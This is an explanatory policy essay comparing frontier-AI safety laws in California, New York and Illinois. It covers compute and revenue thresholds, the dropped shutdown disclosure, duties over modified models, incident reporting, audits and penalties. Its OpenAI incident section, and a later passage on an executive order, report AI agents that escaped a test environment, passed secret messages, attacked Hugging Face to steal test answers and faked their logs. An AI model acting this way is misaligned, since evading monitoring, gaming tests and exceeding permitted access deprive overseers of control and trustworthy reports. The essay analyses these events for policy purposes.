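Newsom could have tried something similar by signing SB 1047 and asking for corrections the following year. That would have worked for a badly drafted clause, such as the definition that seemed to leave out cheap fine-tunes. It would have been harder to address his own objections this way, because the bill regulated models by their size and training cost, and he thought those were the wrong test.

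## What did California enact instead in SB 53?

SB 53 requires the developers of the largest models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, follow what they have published, and report certain serious incidents to the state. It does not require them to be able to shut a model down or to disclose whether they can. It rarely imposes duties on companies that fine-tune someone else's model, and it does not require the original developer to take reasonable care over what a modified copy might do.

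### The report that changed the subject

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three people to advise him: Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. Their Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses, and finished *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June. The report took no position on any particular bill, but four of its eight principles were about transparency or reporting, and none called for a shutdown capability or dealt with liability for modified models.

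Bommasani and colleagues started from how little outsiders knew. They cited an index that scored major developers' openness at an average of 34 percent on training data, 31 percent on how they reduce risks, and 15 percent on their models' effects after release. Companies already produce much of this information for their own use, so publishing it would cost them fairly little.

The Working Group also warned that disclosure is often not enough. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers explain their practices and other people can check them through independent evaluations, whistleblowers and incident reports. It favored legal protection for outside researchers who test models, because they can face bans or lawsuits under companies' terms of service. SB 53 adopted the disclosure part of this approach much more fully than the verification part, and it contains no legal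 protection for outside researchers who test models.

Bommasani and colleagues were skeptical of both thresholds that SB 53 ended up using. They concluded that training compute "should not be used alone" and worked best as an easy first filter for models that deserve a closer look. They also cautioned against generic tests of company size, because a small company such as DeepSeek can build an influential model while a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. They saw more promise in thresholds based on tested risks or on how widely people use a model, though nobody had yet made these practical.

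The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection responded to criticism of compute thresholds by adding a revenue test. The test spares startups, but it isn't the closer look the Working Group had in mind. It also exempts from most of the law the kind of small, capable developer the group had warned about.

The Working Group said less about modified models. In a footnote, it said legislators might want different duties for an original developer and a company that modifies its model, but it did not propose how to distinguish the two. Its most practical idea about downstream effects, which SB 53 did not adopt, was to collect information from the websites that host models for download and the companies that run them for customers. These websites and companies could report how many people use a model, which the developer of an open-weight model may have no way of knowing.

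### How the shutdown disclosure disappeared

SB 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July 2025 Wiener expanded it, announcing in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that the new provisions drew on the Working Group's recommendations. The expanded draft required a developer to publish how it would respond to a critical safety incident involving a model it controlled.

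On July 16 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding an item to those steps: whether the developer could promptly shut down copies of models that it "owned and controlled." The developer would only have had to disclose this, and the item did not cover open-weight copies on other people's machines.

The clause was also narrower than SB 1047's because it covered only copies that the developer both owned and controlled. A version that a customer had fine-tuned on the developer's servers would have met SB 1047's control test, but it would have fallen outside this clause if the customer owned it.

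Even a yes-or-no answer could have been useful. A developer that answered no would have had to explain why to customers, journalists and legislators, and one that falsely answered yes would have violated the bill's ban on misleading statements. But the clause did not require anyone to test the shutdown or estimate how long it would take.

By September 5, the draft no longer included the shutdown disclosure. It simply required developers to describe how they approached "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents," and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Newsom signed on September 29, has the same wording. In its September analysis, the Assembly committee explained that Wiener had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns and listed simpler disclosure requirements among the changes, but it did not mention shutdown. The clause may therefore have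 been removed as part of a general shortening of the list, rather than singled out.

A developer can still include a shutdown procedure in its published framework, but a large developer can face a penalty for failing to comply with its own framework. SB 53 therefore gives cautious developers a reason to leave the procedure out. A developer that includes one can later remove it if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

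### Who has to do what

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A company that trains one is a frontier developer, and it is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. According to the Carnegie Endowment, outside analysts estimated in October 2025 that only a few models exceeded the compute threshold.

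The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
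- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The final wording on cyberattacks is much narrower than the July draft's, which covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" one. A gang that uses a model to help plan and run its own attack now falls outside the definition, however much damage it does, because people are directing the attack. The law also excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a general-purpose model, harm involving a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it, and lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

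The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers:

| | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Not required | Required, with a review every year |
| Transparency report at release | Basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | Also summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement |
| Critical safety incidents | Must report | Must report |
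| Risks from the company's own internal use | No regular report | Confidential summary to the state, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against covered employees | Also an anonymous internal channel |
| Maximum civil penalty | None in the act | $1 million per violation |

The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does in response, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages models that might circumvent oversight inside the company. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these, so a developer with a weak approach could comply by describing it honestly and following it.

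A frontier developer must normally report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office.

The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require harm: unauthorized access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not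 count.

Under SB 53, a company that discovers someone has stolen its most dangerous model does not have to tell the state until somebody is hurt. The July draft would have required companies to report any such theft.

The whistleblower rules protect employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

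In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticizes late amendments that narrowed eligibility for those protections. An engineer whose job doesn't involve safety can still rely on California's general whistleblower law when reporting a violation, but may have no protection when reporting a danger that breaks no law. Such dangers are a real possibility when the law sets so few standards.

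Only the Attorney General can seek the civil penalties. The maximum is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. SB 1047 would have allowed up to $10 million for a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million in computing to train. SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that must report an incident but fails to would face no civil penalty under the act.

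### When someone modifies a model

SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's "derivatives." It counts the computing used for the original training run plus any later fine-tuning or other material modification that "the developer applies," so a company cannot stay below 10^26 operations by calling the last part of its training fine-tuning. Whether the law covers anyone else who changes the model depends on its definition of a frontier developer, a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to reach the threshold.

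Suppose a large developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. A legal-software company with $600 million in annual revenue downloads them and fine-tunes the model on contracts, using 10^22 operations. The result is probably a frontier model, because training it took more than 10^26 operations in total. But the software company is not a frontier developer, because it used only one ten-thousandth of the threshold itself. Its revenue doesn't matter, because only a frontier developer can be a large frontier developer.

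SB 53 therefore doesn't require the software company to produce a framework, transparency report or incident report, and wouldn't even if the company had removed the model's refusals. The July draft was much less clear. It counted "any subsequent fine-tuning" along with the original training, did not specify who had to have done either, and set the revenue threshold at $100 million. Read literally, it could have classified any sizable bank or retailer that adjusted an open model as a large developer.

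The final wording fixes that problem but creates a large gap. A company that modifies a model now becomes a frontier developer only if it uses more than 10^26 operations of its own, over three times what SB 1047 would have required. Two companies can also produce a frontier model without either becoming a frontier developer, for example if one trains it with 9 × 10^25 operations and the other adds 2 × 10^25, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26.

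A modifier may have to report, however, if it is already a frontier developer because of some other model. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model." Nothing in that clause limits it to the developer's own models, so a leading AI company that released a substantially modified version of a competitor's open model would apparently need to publish a report, although a company that had never trained a frontier model could release the same version without one.

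SB 53 does not define "substantially modified." A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a model meets that description, and then follow its own test. This makes some sense because nobody has a good general measure of how much change matters, but it lets a developer choose a test that its routine updates will never meet. Smaller frontier developers do not have to publish a test.

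The original developer's main obligations come at release. The act defines deployment as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software," so a developer that publishes weights is deploying the model for modification. If the developer can foresee that someone will strip the safeguards and that a catastrophe could follow, its framework must address that risk. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments in the transparency report. But SB 53 does not require the developer to test a version without the safeguards, or to withhold the model if the results are bad.

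Under SB 53, the original developer has few duties regarding a copy of its model that a third party has modified. It does not have to publish a new report, track the copy or monitor how people use it. If it discovers a catastrophe involving the copy, it might have to report it, because the reporting duty covers incidents "pertaining to" its frontier models. The law leaves existing rights and remedies in place, so an injured person could still sue the developer or the modifier for negligence.

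### What the narrower law gave up

The law firm ZwillGen lists several SB 1047 requirements that SB 53 lacks: safety procedures before training, annual outside audits, incident reports within 72 hours, the full shutdown capability, and penalties tied to the cost of computing. SB 53 also does not ban releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, impose duties on data centers, or authorize the Attorney General to seek an injunction against a developer over a dangerous model.

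The July amendments would have required annual audits from 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow, but by September the bill no longer required them. By then, Wiener had also dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic supported the bill, but two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed it in September.

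Much of Newsom's criticism of SB 1047 also applies to SB 53. SB 53 uses the same compute threshold, covers even fewer companies because of its revenue test, and does no more to account for the setting in which people use a model. He most likely signed it because its duties are much lighter. A mistake about which models to cover does less damage if the law mostly requires their developers to publish documents.

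There is a reasonable case for that trade. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary promises into commitments that the public can evaluate and the state can enforce. Legislators did not have to decide which safety tests were best, and developers can adopt better ones without waiting for a new law. The law also avoids the worst problem with the early drafts of SB 1047, because developers of open-weight models can comply with all of SB 53's duties.

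Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law provides no systematic way to check whether companies are keeping their promises, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The advocacy group quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough." Disclosure can still shame a company into improving a poor framework, but it cannot show whether a company is following the framework it published.

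### The OpenAI incident

An incident in the summer of 2026 provides the clearest evidence of how SB 53 works in practice. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published by the news site Mission Local, reports that OpenAI was running AI agents through an internal cybersecurity test when they exploited a software flaw to reach the internet. About 1,200 agents found a message board where they left each other secret messages. Some 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to steal the answers to the test. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

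OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. This is easy to accept for the three kinds of incident that require harm, because there was no reported death or injury and nothing close to $1 billion in damage.

It is harder to accept for deception. Agents that falsify their logs are using a deceptive technique against their developer's monitoring, and a test of hacking skill is not obviously "designed to elicit" that deception. The state's position therefore seems to depend on whether the episode demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk." Legislators added that phrase after July, and without it OpenAI would probably have had to report.

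Wiener told Pho that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right about reporting, because the bill covered incidents that increased the risk of a critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. It is much less certain that the bill would have prevented the attack. The agents were running inside OpenAI's own systems, so the company could presumably have stopped them once it decided to. SB 1047's requirement to write down the conditions for a shutdown in advance might have helped more than the ability to shut the agents down.

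The incident also showed how a company can limit outside scrutiny when audits are not required. OpenAI let in investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI research nonprofits, but limited them to 18 days of activity, even though it had noticed irregularities as early as May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. An auditor with a legal right to check compliance might not have had to accept those terms.

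Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation of the attack. Pho also reports that SB 53 did not cover later disclosures of unauthorized access by Anthropic's and Meta's systems, or an earlier incident in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, has since called for a stronger SB 53.

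The public may not learn much more from the state's records. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an annual summary, starting in 2027. Johnson (2025) notes in CalMatters that the summary will be anonymous, so readers will not find out which models were involved.

In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) still defend the law as a critical first step that will produce evidence for later policy. Singer was also a lead writer of the Working Group's report, so this is partly a defense of his own approach, but they concede that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The Working Group had recommended starting with a narrow definition of reportable incidents, so that trivial reports wouldn't overwhelm officials, and revising it regularly.

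Newsom's office answered critics by telling Pho that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, beginning by January 1, 2027, but only for the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. The legislature would have to pass a new law to change any of these definitions.

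## How do the New York and Illinois laws differ from California's?

New York and Illinois copied most of California's SB 53, including its definitions and its reliance on disclosure. Both give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, instead of California's 15 days. New York lets a regulator write further rules, and Illinois requires a yearly independent audit. Neither state requires developers to be able to shut a model down or makes the original developer responsible for the safety of modified copies.

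New York's legislature had first passed a considerably stronger bill. Governor Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to replace almost all of it.

### What New York's legislature passed in June 2025

The RAISE Act passed the New York Senate by 58 votes to 1, according to PolicyRisk's bill tracker *New York S 6953*. The text that legislators approved, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53, but it included no duty to shut models down.

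The bill defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Its duties applied to "large developers," companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. The bill exempted universities doing academic research. If a developer sold all its rights in a model, the buyer took over its duties.

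The June bill also covered some models made by knowledge distillation, which means using a larger model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities. Distillation can produce a powerful model with far fewer than 10^26 operations, so a law based on compute alone will miss many distilled models. The bill counted a model distilled from an original frontier model as a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

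This rule would have covered fewer companies than it seems to. A startup that spent $6 million distilling someone else's model would have produced a frontier model without becoming a large developer, because it had not spent $100 million in total. A company that only distilled models, at the minimum cost for each, would have had to make about twenty to become a large developer. The rule would mostly have stopped the leading companies from treating their own smaller models as exempt. It also did not count models distilled from distilled models.

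The bill set no threshold for fine-tuning. Someone who modified a model would have become a large developer only by spending more than $100 million on training frontier models. The original developer had to describe how it tested whether someone could misuse or modify its model, or use it to create another frontier model, in a way that increased the risk of "critical harm." New York borrowed that term from SB 1047 but changed the figures to death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

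Under the bill, a large developer had to put in place "appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm before deploying a frontier model. It also had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The bill prohibited deployment if it would still create an unreasonable risk. "Deploy" included most of a company's own uses of the model, so the ban could have applied to a system used only internally. The Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction, or for penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

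### Harm done by someone else

The June bill set three conditions for counting harm done by an "intervening human actor," a category that covers most attacks with a modified model. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable "as a probable consequence" of those activities, and the developer had to have been reasonably able to prevent or reduce the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols.

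Foreseeability would have been the hardest condition to meet. A company that publishes a model's weights can be almost certain that someone will remove its refusals. It can also foresee that someone might use the modified model to make a biological weapon, but this is improbable for any one model. A court might have read the condition loosely, because a literal reading would exclude nearly every terrorist attack.

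The conditions were part of the definition of critical harm, so they also limited the release ban and the duty to have safeguards. Read literally, the bill would have let a developer ignore a disaster that depended on an improbable crime, however many people it might kill. This made the release ban weaker for open-weight models than it appeared. SB 1047 did not require the crime to be probable.

The June bill had much stricter rules for reporting incidents. It required a report within 72 hours of several kinds of event that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. These included the theft of model weights, a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and the failure of controls that limited people's ability to modify a model. Under this definition, OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

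Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul removed two provisions from New York's bill, an annual independent audit and protections for whistleblowers, but the text that the legislature passed contains neither. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* places both in earlier drafts, so legislators had dropped them before the governor became involved.

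### What Governor Hochul changed

The bill reached Hochul in December 2025. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), she opened negotiations by proposing to replace it with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53. The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, did not accept that, and negotiations stalled. The two sides eventually agreed to use California's text as the base and strengthen parts of it.

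In her approval memo, a statement that a New York governor can issue when signing a bill, Hochul objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). In a public statement reported by Government Technology, she gave a different reason, that the law would create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government failed to act.

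Her complaint about specificity was fair. The June bill gave developers little guidance on which safeguards were "appropriate" or which risks were "unreasonable," whereas SB 1047 at least listed what a court could consider in judging reasonable care. But the amendment removed these duties instead of making them more specific, and the framework that replaced them has no minimum standard either, so the wish to match California explains the final law better than her complaint does.

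The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the chapter amendment that Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, replaced the whole June text. It removed the release ban, the duty to have safeguards, the rule on distilled models, the conditions for harm by an intervening person, and the Attorney General's express power to seek an injunction. It also lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, and limited them to large frontier developers.

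The amendment also replaced the spending test with California's revenue test of $500 million. City & State points out that many AI developers attract enormous investment while earning little, and that the old test would have covered Chinese companies with lower revenues. Under the new test, a company could spend $1 billion training a model and still avoid most of the law while its revenue stayed below $500 million.

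The final law also dropped the rule about buyers, a less noticed change. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A company that buys a finished model outright and has never trained one therefore seems to have no duties under the law, even if it offers the model to the public.

New York kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. New York also has the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger as California.

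New York's shorter deadline is useful, but less so than it could be, because the state also adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident. Under that definition, even the theft of a model's weights counts only if somebody is hurt. New York will therefore learn quickly about a few disasters but may not learn about the near misses that come before them. If New York interprets the definition as California's Office of Emergency Services has, it would not have required a report on the Hugging Face attack either.

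### What the sponsors won

Gounardes told City & State that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country." Bores said the negotiations had proved that "SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety." Their joint press release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), listed the faster reports, the higher fines for repeat violations and a new enforcement office. But Berman and Oberfield wrote that the law did not go substantively further than California's.

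New York's RAISE Act goes further than California's SB 53 in several respects, as its sponsors said. But calling it the "strongest" was an exaggeration, because the final act has none of SB 53's whistleblower protections.

California requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject in its safety framework. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, which was among the smaller changes the sponsors won. A vague statement of intentions might satisfy California's wording but would be harder to defend under New York's.

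New York's new office may matter much more. It is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, and it can adopt rules to implement the law. It can also consider requiring more information, including what happened after an incident. California gave its Office of Emergency Services no comparable power.

New York could therefore probably revive California's abandoned shutdown disclosure without passing another statute. A rule requiring large developers to state whether they can promptly stop the models they control would fit the office's power to seek information about safety. Requiring them to have that capability would be much harder to justify, because the act imposes no such duty.

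Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and three people officials can contact. The company must renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. This is registration rather than licensing, because the office does not judge whether the model is safe. A company that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day, which is a weak deterrent for a business with $500 million in revenue.

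### Reports about a model that someone else has modified

Hochul's memo made one point about modified models, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). If a frontier developer files an incident report about a frontier model "modified by an unaffiliated third party," the report may, "as appropriate," describe the limits of the developer's knowledge about the incident.

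The point is sensible for open-weight models. A developer might learn from a newspaper that criminals had used an altered copy of its model, and never find out who altered it or how. Without some allowance for this, the developer could worry that an incomplete report would break the law.

The final law contains no such sentence. Its closest provision lets any developer file an amended report if it learns more after filing its first one. That helps a developer that is still investigating, but the memo also addressed facts the developer might never be able to discover.

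A developer can probably still say in its report what it does not know. The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. In the description, the developer can state that a stranger modified the weights and that it has no access to the altered copy. The act's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

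It is harder to tell whether the developer has to report at all. The duty covers incidents "pertaining to" "its frontier models." A modified copy still contains most of what the original developer created, but someone else made and controls it. The memo treated developer reports about such copies as possible, but the words "if any" left open whether they were required. The amendment didn't resolve this, so it would help if the new office settled it by rule.

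The memo was about the contents of a report, so Berman and Oberfield go too far in interpreting it as softening "the sting of liability" by letting companies explain what other people controlled. A separate clause in both versions of the law preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

### What Illinois added

According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the Illinois Senate passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, by 52 to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, and the Republican leaders of both chambers were among the sponsors. When Governor Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, he said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but that many of them were "captive to special interests," the Daily Herald reported.

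The act covers the same two groups of developers as SB 53, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Like SB 53, it therefore doesn't cover someone who downloads a model and fine-tunes it cheaply.

Cooley advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether New York's nearly identical definition covers them, though it will cover few of them. The advice matters more for a developer that trained its own model with slightly less than 10^26 operations, because further training could take the model over the threshold.

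Levi and colleagues note that Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Every year, a large frontier developer must hire a third-party auditor that has experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and take no copies or notes.

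The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

Illinois's audit provision fills the most obvious gap in SB 53. Unlike the outside investigators of OpenAI's incident, an Illinois auditor would have a legal right to the necessary material, but only to check compliance with the part of the act that covers frameworks, transparency reports and related disclosures. That part doesn't include the duty to report incidents to the state.

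The audit also can't strengthen a weak framework, because a company that promises very little can easily comply. The company chooses and pays the auditor, and the act does not require it to change auditors after a set number of years, so an auditor that hopes to be rehired has some reason to be lenient.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to both the emergency management agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as in the other two states. The act encourages but does not require them to report incidents involving smaller models.

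Illinois has the same maximum penalties as New York, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A large developer can be penalized if it fails to publish a required document, have an audit, report an incident or follow its own framework, or if it makes materially false statements about its risks or compliance. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. Unlike New York, Illinois also protects whistleblowers. A large developer must send a monthly update on the investigation to anyone who uses its anonymous internal channel.

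The Illinois act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an annual audit begin on January 1, 2028. A company that first becomes a large frontier developer after the later date, or shortly before it, has 90 days before the audit requirement applies. In 2027, a large developer's transparency report must summarize risk assessments done under its framework, although Illinois will not yet require it to have one. Most companies will already have a framework because of SB 53, so this should cause little trouble.

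Illinois also lets only the state regulate frontier models, so Chicago cannot adopt stricter rules of its own. If a suitable federal standard appears and it requires independent audits, a developer could comply with the whole Illinois act by following that standard. New York's equivalent clause covers only incident reports.

### The four laws compared

The table gives SB 1047 as the California legislature passed it and the RAISE Act as amended in 2026.

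| | California SB 1047 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations costing more than $100 million; large fine-tuners; operators of large computing clusters | Developers that use more than 10^26 operations; fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds as SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York; academic research exempt | Same thresholds as SB 53 |
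| Shutdown capability | Required before training, for everything the developer controls | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Release ban | Yes, if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | None based on risk; large developers must file a disclosure statement | None based on risk; large developers must file a disclosure statement |
| Third-party modification | Original developer owes reasonable care over derivatives; modifier becomes a developer at 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million | No duty to make others' modified copies safe; modifier becomes a frontier developer only by using more than 10^26 operations itself | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
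| Audits | Annual, from 2026 | None | None | Annual for large developers, from 2028 |
| Reporting deadlines | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risks | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risks |
| Maximum civil penalties for developers | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat; damages also available | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement |
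| Private lawsuits under the act | None for victims | None for victims; employees can sue over retaliation | None | None |
| Effective date | Never; vetoed | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |

### One attack under each law

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue spends $200 million on computing to train a model using 2 × 10^26 operations, then publishes the weights. A hobbyist spends $10,000 fine-tuning a copy until it no longer refuses anything, then posts it online. A criminal group downloads this version, tells it to disable an electric grid that serves customers in several states, and leaves it to work unsupervised. The blackout kills 60 people. Assume all four laws are fully in force and apply to the company.

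SB 1047's main requirements would have applied to the company before the attack. The company would have had to test what people could do with modified versions, take reasonable care over safeguards, and keep the model private if the risk was unreasonable. If it had tested only the version that refused, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to $20 million, as well as damages. The shutdown capability would not have stopped the attack, because the criminals controlled the copy. The company would probably not have had to report the attack either, because the reporting duty covered the company's own model and the derivatives it controlled.

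Under SB 53, the company would need to publish a framework and a transparency report summarizing its risk assessments. It could lawfully release the model even if those assessments were alarming, as long as it disclosed them honestly and followed its framework. If the attack counted as a critical safety incident, the company would have 15 days to report it. The law covers this kind of harm, because the death toll is high enough and the model acted without human oversight. The company could still argue that its release did not materially contribute to the harm, or that the hobbyist's version was no longer one of its models.

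The same arguments would arise under the RAISE Act, but the deadline would be shorter, at 72 hours. The company could report that it did not know who had altered the model, despite the missing sentence from Hochul's memo. Under the June 2025 version, New York could also have asked whether the company should have released the model, and the company would have replied that mass murder was not a probable consequence of the release.

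Illinois would require the same report to be sent to two state bodies within 72 hours. An auditor would also check each year whether the company had carried out the pre-release risk assessments promised in its framework. If it hadn't, the public could learn this from the audit report even if the Attorney General suspected nothing.

The company's license could matter in all three states with laws in force by then. Their definitions of a critical safety incident include "unauthorized" modification of a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury. The hobbyist's fine-tuning was authorized if the license allowed any change, but arguably unauthorized if the license prohibited removing safeguards. In that case, the company might have to report even a single death. Legislators were probably thinking of hackers breaking into a developer's computers, so a court might reject this reading.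 But if the criminals had directed every step themselves, it could be the only basis for requiring a report, because a cyberattack under human supervision is not a catastrophic risk under these laws.

Under all three laws, the company would owe a civil penalty only if it had broken a disclosure duty, failed to report, or departed from its own framework, not for the deaths themselves. The families could still sue for negligence under existing law.

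The hobbyist would have no duties under any of the four laws, because $10,000 of fine-tuning is far below every threshold for a modifier. Prosecutors and the victims would have to rely on other laws. If the modifier were instead a rival AI company that had trained its own frontier model, SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would apparently require it to publish a transparency report when it released a substantially modified version. It would also have a weaker argument than the original developer that it need not report the attack because the altered model was not one of "its" models.

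## Should a state be able to order a shutdown itself?

A state shutdown order would be most useful when a developer could stop a dangerous model but refused or hesitated. It would do little about copies outside the developer's control. There is a good case for this power if each order is temporary, rests on specified evidence and is quickly reviewed by a court. The laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois do not expressly give it to officials. California's governor backed the idea in November 2026, and less than three weeks later legislators introduced a bill to create the power.

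### Why shutdown came back

Executive Order N-9-26 described two kinds of incident without naming any company. In the first, people had apparently tried to use AI products to create biological weapons. In the second, AI agents, sometimes working together, had defeated their developers' security controls and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. By November, the Governor of California was referring to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The best-known example is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

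The attempts to make weapons are fairly weak evidence that a state needs the power to order a shutdown. A developer can usually respond by closing one person's account and fixing the safeguard that failed, while everyone else goes on using the model. Agents that break out of a test are a better reason to want a way to shut a model down, because the model itself is doing the damage and the developer is running it.

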